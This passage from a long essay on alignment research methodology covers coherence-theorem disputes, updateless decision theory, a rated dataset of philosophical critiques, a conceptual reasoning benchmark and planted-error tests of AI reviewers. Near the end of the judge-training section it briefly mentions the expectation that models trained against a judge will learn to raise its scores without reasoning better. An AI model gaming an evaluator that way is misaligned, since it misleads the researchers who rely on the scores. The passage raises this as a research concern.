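The people in this discussion classified the first line of the argument in three ways. Thornley called it a false statement about mathematics. Shah thought it was mostly loose shorthand. He pointed out that translating a theorem into English always leaves something out, often because an assumption is part of a definition. His own small theorem assumes completeness without using the word, since the agent has a price for every switch. Other commenters treated the fault as an overclaim. David Johnston wrote that some people in AI safety had treated theorems about rationality as theorems about which AI systems will succeed.

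Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematics within a day. Both accepted that if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether authors had made a serious mistake by leaving out these conditions.

We can test the shorthand defence by putting the conditions back and checking whether the rest of the argument still works. It doesn't, because nothing in the second line is about complete preferences. The argument now needs another premise, that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and Kulveit, Habryka and Thornley were arguing about that premise. An author can reasonably omit a condition that no reader would question, but not the one the conclusion depends on. Shah partly agreed, since he thought it fair to criticize authors for not highlighting an important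 condition, but he would have chosen a different one, that the AI has goals or preferences at all.

The sentences that Thornley collected in an appendix don't all deserve the same verdict. In a 2007 paper, Steve Omohundro claimed to have shown that an agent can be free of vulnerabilities only if its preferences are "representable by a utility function". He claimed a proof, and according to Thornley the derivation ignores completeness, so this is a checkable error. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky summarized the theorems with a template: if you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, you have coherence property Y. Nobody can refute that until someone fills in X and Y. But he also wrote there that if your behaviour doesn't fit expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot", which is the false claim in colloquial form. Another author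 introduced a similar statement with the word "roughly", which makes the defence that it was only shorthand more plausible. The appendix even quotes an essay in which Shah argued that coherence arguments do not show that AI will be goal-directed.

The texts therefore support Thornley's classification of the sentence as he stated it and of the quotations that assert it outright. Using the sentence to predict how advanced AI will behave is also an overclaim. The sentence is shorthand only where the author signals that it is rough and no important conclusion depends on the missing condition. After these corrections, the remaining disagreement is about framing, specifically whether expected utility maximization is a good model of advanced AI. We can't answer that question by citing the theorems or by pointing out what they leave out.

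The term "coherence theorem" remained in use after the criticism. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, August 2024) presented a result for a simple setting in which each state and action fully determine the next state, and values concern only the final state. Because the setting is stated first, readers can see which assumptions to argue about.

### A review that reports assumptions without calling them errors

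Peer reviewers usually have to reduce disagreements like these to a decision to accept or reject. But for each accepted paper at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory, the organizers offered one reviewer $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", which appears alongside the authors' own and helps people decide whether to read the paper. The instructions asked for caveats, strengths, weaknesses and connections to earlier work, but no overall verdict. Reviewers were to describe specific deficiencies instead of calling something weak. The authors had to accept the text but could ask for changes. The organizers had worried about conflict between reviewers and authors, but found very little.

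Daniel Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory (UDT). The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* presents UDT as a response to agents whose desires conflict over time. Roughly, an agent that follows UDT carries out the plan it would have chosen in advance, even if it has since learned something that makes the plan look bad. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would trust itself, meaning that it would not want to rewrite its own decision procedure. He first defined a fair decision problem as one that penalizes a procedure only for its decisions. He then proved that, in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which that expectation is justified.

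Herrmann said the theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". One is that copies of an agent can recognize each other as copies and coordinate. Another concerns what counts as the same agent. If one copy sees red and another sees green, the paper treats them as two instances, and it treats a single agent that might see either colour the same way. Herrmann noted that this suits updateless theories better than theories on which an agent should always update on what it sees. He did not call any of this a mistake, and he welcomed Demski's openness about designing the framework to prove results about UDT, but he said this limits the framework's use for deciding between the two kinds of theory.

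Herrmann also remarked that it is hard to evaluate decision theories because "many evaluation methods presuppose the very issues at stake". A standard puzzle illustrates this. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. A policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but now paying just costs you $100. UDT, which recommends paying, wins if we score decision theories by how well their plans do on average before the toss, but loses if we score them by the best choice given what you now know. Each scoring method already assumes an answer to whether agents should update.

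In *Coherent Care*, Demski wrote that some of his friends remain unconvinced by UDT, and that people who don't see its appeal are missing something. His friends have presumably heard the arguments, and neither side has shown that the other made a mistake. A reviewer would be taking a side if they marked the paper's assumptions as errors, but would hide the dispute from readers if they didn't mention those assumptions at all.

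### Does the label "pre-paradigmatic" protect weak work?

If informed people can reject a framing without refuting it, authors can excuse any criticism as a difference of framing, to be expected in a young field. Turner made this complaint in a 2023 discussion, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. He wrote, with what he called medium-high confidence, that alignment theorizing often "protects itself from falsification" with words such as "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" (work meant to clarify concepts before anyone can build a theory on them). He thought it was no coincidence that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions about anything before "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capabilities. Another user in the same discussion also complained of unfalsifiable claims, and wanted people who make claims about alignment to produce a working demonstration.

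One reader of Turner's comments worried that if people in a field can't tell good research from bad, they may come to treat research as good when respected researchers approve of it, and researchers may become respected by producing what the others approve of. The reader suggested competitions in which judges compare anonymous proposals point by point.

Defenders of early conceptual work reply that demanding tests too soon can stop people from finding out what to test. One acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to approach an opaque and possibly intractable problem, and that other researchers might sensibly choose more concrete ones, but still felt strongly that deconfusion was worth investing in. History gives this some support. The early electrical researchers Kuhn describes could not have tested a theory of repulsion while they regarded the bouncing chaff as a mechanical accident. The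 class in *Proofs and Refutations* would have learned less if the teacher had refused to discuss Euler's formula until somebody defined "polyhedron" perfectly.

Demski's experience gives some support to both sides. In *Research Reflections*, he wrote that researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field have to rely on their own taste to judge their progress. Over about a decade, he watched partnerships begin with a common project and then drift apart. In 2025, however, he felt that his work and that of several colleagues had begun to converge, and he was surprised to find that their mathematical tools had become useful for his own paper. A defender can say that the years of separate exploration were useful, while a critic can say that the feedback loop would produce exactly this feeling of convergence among colleagues. Demski also said that others might not share the feeling.

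The label "pre-paradigmatic" can fairly explain why a paper has unfamiliar definitions or no experiment. It doesn't excuse an invalid proof, a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, or a word that changes meaning, because readers can find these errors without a paradigm. Turner is right that a framing is weak if nothing could count against it, but testability isn't sufficient. His own theorems about power were precise and other people could check them, yet he came to regard years of work on them as misdirected.

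### How to tell them apart

To tell the two apart, a critic can accept the author's definitions and assumptions for the sake of argument. If the objection still holds, it identifies an error; otherwise, it is about framing. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample to the natural latents theorem used the original authors' measure of distance, so the original statement was wrong even within its own framing. Kulveit disputes the assumption that advanced AI will have complete preferences, but not the mathematics built on it.

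Proposing a correction can also help distinguish an error from a disagreement about framing. Shah and Thornley found a sentence they could both accept, which suggests that the original had a definite fault. Demski's friends could add all his assumptions to the statement of his theorems and agree that the theorems are true, without becoming any more inclined to accept UDT.

The length of a dispute is a poor guide to whether it is about framing or error. Thornley believed that the false claim about coherence theorems had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, and an error can last that long because few people look up the theorems. Authors can also disguise an error as a framing by changing a definition after each counterexample. This is suspicious when the new definition only serves to exclude the latest counterexample.

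A framing that nobody can refute today may still turn out mistaken. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed the postulate was false, derived many strange but mostly correct results, and rejected them as contrary to the nature of a straight line. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described a model in which the other axioms hold and the postulate fails. Mathematicians had been mistaken to ask how to prove the postulate from the other axioms, because Beltrami's model showed that no such proof could exist.

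Evidence usually doesn't fully settle a disagreement about framing. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a substance called the ether, and asked how fast the Earth moves through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of this motion. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that moving objects contract, and his mature theory made the same predictions as Einstein's, which had no ether. Physicists eventually abandoned the ether because it added nothing to the predictions, although no experiment had ruled out Lorentz's version.

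The closest case in alignment is Turner's change of mind about whether trained systems pursue reward. He wasn't responding to a counterexample, so his change of mind does not refute researchers who still find it useful to model those systems as pursuing reward.

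## Do experts agree about flaws when nobody knows the answer?

Thornley and Shah soon agreed on the mathematics behind the coherence argument, though not on how serious the mistake was. Carlsmith thought that analytic philosophers, similarly, often agree about which objections are forceful but not about the answers. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to measure this kind of agreement.

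They studied questions that are conceptual in much the same sense as Carlsmith's conceptual research. They argue that people can judge arguments about such questions more reliably than they can judge the conclusions. Judging the arguments should be easier if the judge sees the text being criticized and rates each quality separately.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it gives no clear guidance when the amount of good at stake is infinite. This objection is hard to refute, but nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Bob could object instead that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions about killing one person to save five. That objection is more central to the theory but will always depend on intuition. People can agree on all of this without agreeing on whether utilitarianism is true.

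Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. They have less support for this, mainly the observation that people weigh arguments when they make up their minds. They acknowledge that few big philosophical debates have been settled.

### What the raters scored

The dataset pairs short texts, called positions, with critiques that try to refute them. The 2025 version has 442 positions from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources, on topics including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of its 951 critiques. The team deliberately included many model-written critiques on which its best automated judges disagreed.

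Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Scale | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | The critique's own statements are true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can work out exactly what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
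| Single issue | The critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | The critique is good, all things considered |

The first two scales, centrality and strength, have fairly exact definitions. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because without X the chance of Z drops from 75% to 50%, losing a third of its value. Strength is the share of a reader's confidence in the attacked claims that the critique removes. Multiplying the two gives how far the critique refutes the whole position, and raters start from this product when choosing the overall score.

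These scales separate whether a flaw is real from whether it matters. In the invented argument about an honest model, a critic who corrects the percentage would score 1 for correctness and strength but close to 0 for centrality, and so close to 0 overall. A critic who challenges the inference from one model to all future models would score high on every scale.

Under their written instructions, raters should also be charitable to an ambiguous text, giving most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Suppose a critic of the honesty argument writes only that nobody tested the model for concealment. The author could answer that "honest" just meant truthful, and the critique would score badly. To score well, the critic would have to show that the argument fails on both readings, as the substitution test does. Raters who follow this rule will agree more than raters who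 each decide how generous to be, but someone who wanted to penalize authors for ambiguity would choose a different rule.

### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

One position in the dataset claims to cross the is–ought gap, the supposed impossibility of deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
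3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The author points out that the first premise is a fact about what somebody believes and the second is a fact about whether those beliefs are true. The conclusion that follows from them is a moral claim.

Two of the critiques accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but object that one premise already contains an "ought". They differ on which premise.

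| Critique | Overall scores from three raters |
|---|---|
| The first premise already contains an "ought" | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 |
| The second premise is itself a claim about what people ought to do | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because we can report a belief without sharing it. A historian who writes that the Aztecs thought they ought to sacrifice prisoners has made no moral claim. According to the raters, the second critique succeeds because the argument works only if its second premise is a moral claim, though it looks like a factual one. The premise has to mean that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

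Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored the first critique 0.9. It correctly identified the premise as only describing a belief, but still classified it as containing hidden moral content. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes.

The raters seem right to agree almost unanimously on the first critique, since anyone can check the difference between reporting a belief and endorsing it. Their scores for the second are easier to question. A defender of the argument could say that the second premise implies no "ought" by itself, because it would be equally true of an aunt who had no moral beliefs. That reply may fail, but it's serious enough that a score of 1, which means the critique refutes the position, looks a little overconfident. So raters can agree almost perfectly on a question that a well-informed outsider might still dispute.

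### How far apart were the raters?

To compare two sets of ratings, the team calculated a loss, which is 0 when they are identical:

loss = 0.5 × (difference in overall score)
+ 0.2 × (difference in centrality × strength)
+ 0.1 × (difference in correctness) + 0.1 × (difference in clarity)
+ 0.05 × (difference in dead weight) + 0.05 × (difference in single issue)

If the human rater gives a critique a clarity score below 0.5, meaning it is too unclear to follow, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with a weight of 0.5.

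For the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from those of Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, for a loss of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's only on correctness, by 0.2, for a loss of 0.02.

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often divide the same product differently between the two. One critique in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically. Cooper scored it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper may have read the critique as making a bigger claim with weaker support.

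For the main test of agreement, the team chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and for some further time in writing, and revised their ratings. The team compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings:

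| Ratings | Average loss against the final average |
|---|---|
| First ratings, depending on the rater | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings, depending on the rater | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 |

A rater would get a loss of 0.06 by being a little under 0.09 away from the average on both the overall score and the product, and matching it on everything else. That is close agreement for questions about ethics and free will. But the average includes each rater's own scores, which makes the raters look closer to each other than they are. If two people give 0.4 and 0.6, they are 0.2 apart, but each is only 0.1 from the average.

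Unlike Cohen's kappa, the formula also doesn't correct for chance. Most critiques in the published examples are clear, keep to one issue and contain no dead weight, so raters will nearly always agree on those scales whatever they think of the argument. Many critiques in the dataset are also plainly weak (the average overall score is a bit over 0.3), and raters need little insight to agree that they are weak.

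Ratings from outside the test give a better idea of how closely two reviewers working alone would agree. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, the average loss between Oesterheld's ratings and Cooper's first ones was 0.139. For two other raters, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner, it was 0.151 and 0.159. By the same conversion, the raters typically differed by a fifth of the scale or slightly more. GPT-5's loss on the same critiques was between 0.20 and 0.21, so the experts were closer to one another than the model was to Cooper, but not by a large margin.

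### What they disagreed about

The most common causes of large initial disagreements were different interpretations of the position or the critique, and different ideas of how detailed a critique must be to refute anything. Rival philosophical views were seldom the cause. Some disagreements about correctness arose only because someone had misjudged what proportion of the statements were true, and these were usually easy to resolve.

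One position was a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where or when one is, or which of several copies one is. Even with Oesterheld on the team, the raters debated whether the post's conclusion was that such beliefs still matter to people who care only about what to do, or whether this was one of several conclusions. A critique of the post's opening assumption is much more central on some of these readings than on others.

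Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to use. One position was that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. According to the critique, an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to the principle behind it. The raters tried to consider both the critique's initial appeal and its strength after those objections, but they didn't always weigh the two the same way.

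After discussion, the raters were within 0.3 of one another on the vast majority of the cases where they had first disagreed widely. They came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while still holding opposite views about its conclusion. The thesis predicts this, but it is a single case. A remaining gap of 0.3 is also not small, and in the middle of the strength scale, raters sometimes found no concrete reason for gaps nearly that large.

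Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters understood a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another case concerned the position that being poor doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique's objection is that it would be odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Three raters gave overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave 0.35. They differed over how compelling the example is, and no further fact about the two people in it would settle that.

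The last position is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices, so the question was how far the position already accounted for this. Critics of Turner's theorems about power faced a similar question, because Turner and colleagues had already listed most of the weaknesses a critic might raise.

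### Agreement among colleagues

Raters who discuss their ratings for a whole working day may converge because they notice things they had missed, or because they find it uncomfortable to keep disagreeing with each other. Cooper and colleagues tried to prevent convergence from discomfort by telling raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed with it.

They also have some evidence that conformity was not the main cause. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her own. Her average loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so most of her movement towards the group's view happened before she knew what it was. She could see ratings from the best language models, but thought they helped much less than rechecking. Part of the fall was inevitable, because her own final ratings count towards the average and were probably close to her rechecked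 ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the initial disagreement came from carelessness, which a reviewer can reduce by rereading.

The first ratings are better evidence than the final ones because raters had not yet had a chance to conform. The team also measured whether raters' first ratings put pairs of critiques of the same position in the right order, with a larger penalty for a mistake the further apart the two were. Measured against the final average, the raters' losses were between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. Random guessing scored 0.173 on the whole dataset. The raters therefore mostly knew from the start which critiques were better, though the team warns that these figures are very uncertain with so few critiques.

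Conformity can also begin long before the rating. The four people who rated all 52 critiques are co-authors of the paper. They know one another, work on similar questions and helped decide what the scores mean. The paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results, especially where a critique appeals to intuition. A harder test would be to have Thornley, Habryka and Yudkowsky separately rate critiques of the coherence argument. Agreement among them would be much more informative, because they disagree about the framing.

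Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most have no second rating. In the example about freedom, the other three raters scored the critique roughly twice as high as she did. If she had been the only rater, the dataset would contain her score of 0.35 and no sign that others would disagree.

The team lists other limitations. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. Raters weren't told where a critique came from, but could often guess from the style. An automated judge could therefore score well by recognizing the style, without understanding the critiques, and the team may have been too kind to its own work. When the team first offered the dataset to other researchers, only a small minority of it concerned AI safety or decision theory, so the results may not carry over to arguments about alignment.

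The test also used existing critiques, so it measured whether people agree that a proposed flaw is real and important, but not whether they would have found the same flaws in an unmarked text.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset has since grown and become part of a public benchmark for language models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, still have a single rating.

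The index, which Redwood Research built in collaboration with Anthropic, combines three tests:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which researchers check for consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

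The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model that gave every critique half the experts' score would still get 100. The estimated ceiling is 85 because the human ratings are noisy. A perfect judge would lose points whenever a rater misread a critique or picked 0.6 where 0.5 would have done as well. With the weights in the table, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

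The team estimated the 85 from how much the raters agree, so it accounts for their individual mistakes but not for mistakes they share. Their agreement is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it doesn't establish that they are valid. If the raters all overrate a certain kind of argument, a model that overrates it too will gain points.

On 10 August 2026, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on the whole index. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of slowing, so later models have probably done better. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, also included the test in a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

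The decision theory questions show how a test can separate errors from framings. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have objectively correct answers and count towards the score, while another 130 are about attitudes and don't count. One attitude question is about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is right, so neither answer counts as a mistake. They do agree on what each theory recommends, so a model that gets that wrong has made an error. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

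### Contradictions as errors

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answer or asking an expert. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability that some company will train a scheming AI system by 2035. In a separate conversation, it gives a 30% probability that some company will do so and fail to notice. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more likely, and at least one of the two answers is wrong whatever happens by 2035.

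ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such rules, in 18 types. Language models wrote them, and the index uses only the 567 that the team checked by hand. A human author's forecasts can break the same rules, which would be a checkable error even in the most speculative essay.

Some rules are safer than others because nobody in these debates disputes them. One is that adding a condition to a claim can't make it more probable. But a rule that required a model to rank every pair of options would assume that preferences should be complete, which is disputed, and a model that broke it might only have a preferential gap.

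A contradiction doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, and a set of answers without contradictions may be wrong throughout. A model that replied "50%" to every question would never break the rule about added conditions. One measure in *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset for testing beliefs and reasoning separately, has the same limitation. It counts how often a model accepts the premises of a valid inference but rejects the conclusion, so a model that believed every statement it saw, true or false, would have a perfect record. The dataset therefore also labels which statements are true and which inferences are valid, and people can supply such labels only where they know the answer.

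*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to concepts. Researchers ask a model to write something that meets a criterion, then ask it in a new prompt whether the text does. For example, one could ask for a paragraph that contains an overclaim, then ask whether it contains one. If the model answers no, it either wrote or judged the paragraph wrongly, and we should hesitate to use it to look for overclaims. But a model that labeled every confident sentence an overclaim would pass easily, because it would apply the same mistaken definition both times.

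### Training a model to spot weak critiques

If Cooper's ratings follow a pattern, a model should be able to learn it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning beforehand. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a critique would score 7.5 if the model split its probability equally between 7 and 8. They then trained the model on a few hundred critiques to put most of its probability near the expert's rating, and tested it on critiques left out of the training.

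They repeated this with five different divisions of the data, and the trained model beat the original every time. On the measure that compares pairs of critiques, it closed about half the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert had given 0.1 or less. In one of the five divisions, the results were:

| Weak critiques written by | Number | Original model's average score | Original model scored 0.9 or more | Trained model scored 0.9 or more |
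|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model rated nearly a third of the worthless model-written critiques as excellent, possibly because it mistook fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. Selection may also have contributed, because the dataset's builders favoured critiques that earlier automated judges had found difficult or had rated too highly.

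Training might have taught the model only to distrust a certain style. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded versions, but on the translations it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect that this was partly because they had stopped training too early. They tried longer training in only one division, where the trained model was already ahead on the translations, and its error there fell from 0.084 to 0.055. The model had therefore learned more than the wording, but the researchers note that it could still be relying on superficial features that survive a paraphrase, such as how specific a critique is.

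A few hundred examples would be very unlikely to produce this improvement if the ratings were arbitrary. But the improvement is mostly at the bottom of the scale, where the human raters also found it easiest to explain their differences. So there is less reason to trust a trained judge on a critique that deserves 0.4 or 0.6, and many serious objections to alignment arguments probably belong in that range.

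The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to reason better about conceptual questions. They expect those models to learn to get high scores from the judge without reasoning any better. Even a judge without this weakness would have been trained mainly on one person's ratings, including any like the 0.35 that three colleagues thought much too low.

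## What does an error-catching rate measure when the errors are known?

When people say that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, they mean the reviewer finds them in an unmarked text. Cooper and colleagues' raters didn't have to do that.

To calculate the percentage of errors caught, researchers need a full list of the errors, which ordinary papers don't come with. They can create one by planting the errors themselves. Otherwise, they can have several reviewers read the same text independently, then estimate the total number of errors from how much the reviewers' findings overlap.

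### Eight errors in a medical paper

Medical editors planted errors to test human reviewers long before AI systems could review papers. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997) describes a study at the BMJ, the medical journal Smith then edited. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, a recall of 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

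In 2015 Smith cited this result in *Times Higher Education* as evidence that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, answered that she had been one of the reviewers. She had told the journal that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three of them, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She was sure that many other reviewers had done the same. Even if all three flaws were on the list of eight, her recall was only 38%, although she had seen enough to reject the paper.

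Smith replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. He added that the BMJ had done such studies more than once and that most reviewers still missed most errors. One of the later studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), randomised 607 reviewers to test whether training would help.

Neither Smith nor Greenhalgh gave figures for how many reviewers had stopped early, so Greenhalgh's letter doesn't explain the low average. But it does identify a problem with recall as a measure, because recall depends on when reviewers stop writing as well as on what they notice. Recall also gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a trivial one.

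### Planting errors for AI reviewers

Researchers now use the same method to test AI systems. Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker, which looks for objective mistakes in machine learning papers, on five papers that team members had co-written. They made three copies of each paper and put six mistakes into every copy, for a total of 90. Over three runs, the checker found 60% of these mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worse on mistakes in the text (56%) and in cross-references (54%).

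Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors on a much larger scale. One language model altered passages in papers from eight subject areas, and a second discarded changes that were only typos or did no harm. A reviewing system got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered passage and another model judged that its explanation matched the planted error. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors. The same model found 59.8% when given the whole paper and one instruction to review it.

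For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100, and the commercial service Reviewer3 caught 30.

| Study | Papers | Planted errors | Best single system | All systems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5, in 15 altered copies | 90 | 60% (only one tested) | – |
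| Nguyen and colleagues | 74, with the main results from 24 | 3,365 in all 74 | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models using OpenAIReview) |
| Litvak | 10 | 100 | 71% | 93% |

Litvak remarked on how similar the two best results are. The similarity is probably partly luck, because whoever plants the errors can change recall a lot by making them easier or harder to find. Litvak's first batch was so basic that the models' recall was near 100%, and it took several attempts to produce harder errors. GPT-5.5's score of 71 therefore reflects how difficult Litvak made the errors as well as how good the model is at finding them.

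The detection rate also depends on the subject and the kind of error. Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 92% of the errors in econometrics papers but 46% of those in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the faulty steps in reasoning, but 47% of the small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, by contrast, did best on mathematics. Both results can be true because "a mathematical mistake" covers both a wrong subscript and an invalid proof, but neither measures how well AI finds mathematical mistakes in general.

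Automated reviewers also stop early. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Reviewer3, which found 26.5% of the errors they planted, gives only its five to ten most important comments per paper. A system limited to ten comments can't report forty planted errors, even if it can detect them all.

Some planted errors may not be errors. One of Nguyen's team checked 40 of the alterations by hand and judged that 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. If those proportions hold for the rest, a perfect reviewer would score between 82.5% and 95%, depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted. Litvak checked some of the 100 errors but not every one in detail.

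### Errors that consist of missing text

Litvak introduced seven errors that no system caught, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting the data) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about the omission.

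Nothing in the edited paper is false, so a strict reader could deny that it contains an error. Bianchi and colleagues' definition of an objective mistake would probably exclude the omission. Litvak counted it as an error because readers need the missing information to judge the result.

Omissions matter a lot in conceptual alignment writing. Turner's list of caveats about the power theorems, for example, left out the one he later considered most important, so a reviewer had no sentence to mark as wrong. If AI reviewers are as bad at catching missing premises as they were at catching missing disclosures, high recall on altered sentences would be weak evidence that they are useful for reviewing such essays.

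### False alarms

When set to reason at length, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors. Without the extra reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Most comments in both lists were therefore about something else. Some may have been about real errors that were in the papers before Litvak altered them, and others were probably false alarms, but nobody checked. Dividing 71 by 512 gives 14%, but that isn't the model's precision, because it counts every real error outside the planted list as a false alarm.

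Bianchi and colleagues confirmed by hand that 263 of 316 flags were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it lost a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√n reached the checker as 1/n. Every paper in that sample had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake, so precision could differ in papers with only minor flags.

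Readers can easily miss a change of denominator in figures like these. According to the abstract of Bianchi and colleagues' paper, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies. According to the body of the paper, it proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were correct. So 75.8% is the share of proposed fixes that were correct, and the checker proposed correct fixes for only 65% of the confirmed mistakes.

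Asking authors to judge the comments on their papers is cheaper than hiring experts. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users liked 407 of its 27,587 comments and disliked 283. A language model then sorted the dislikes by their likely cause. It classified 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed, though the team thought some of those were minor. Treating the votes as ground truth would therefore have counted dozens of correct comments as mistakes. The votes also cover only 2.5% of the comments, and people may be more likely to vote when a comment pleases or annoys them.

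### How many errors does a paper contain?

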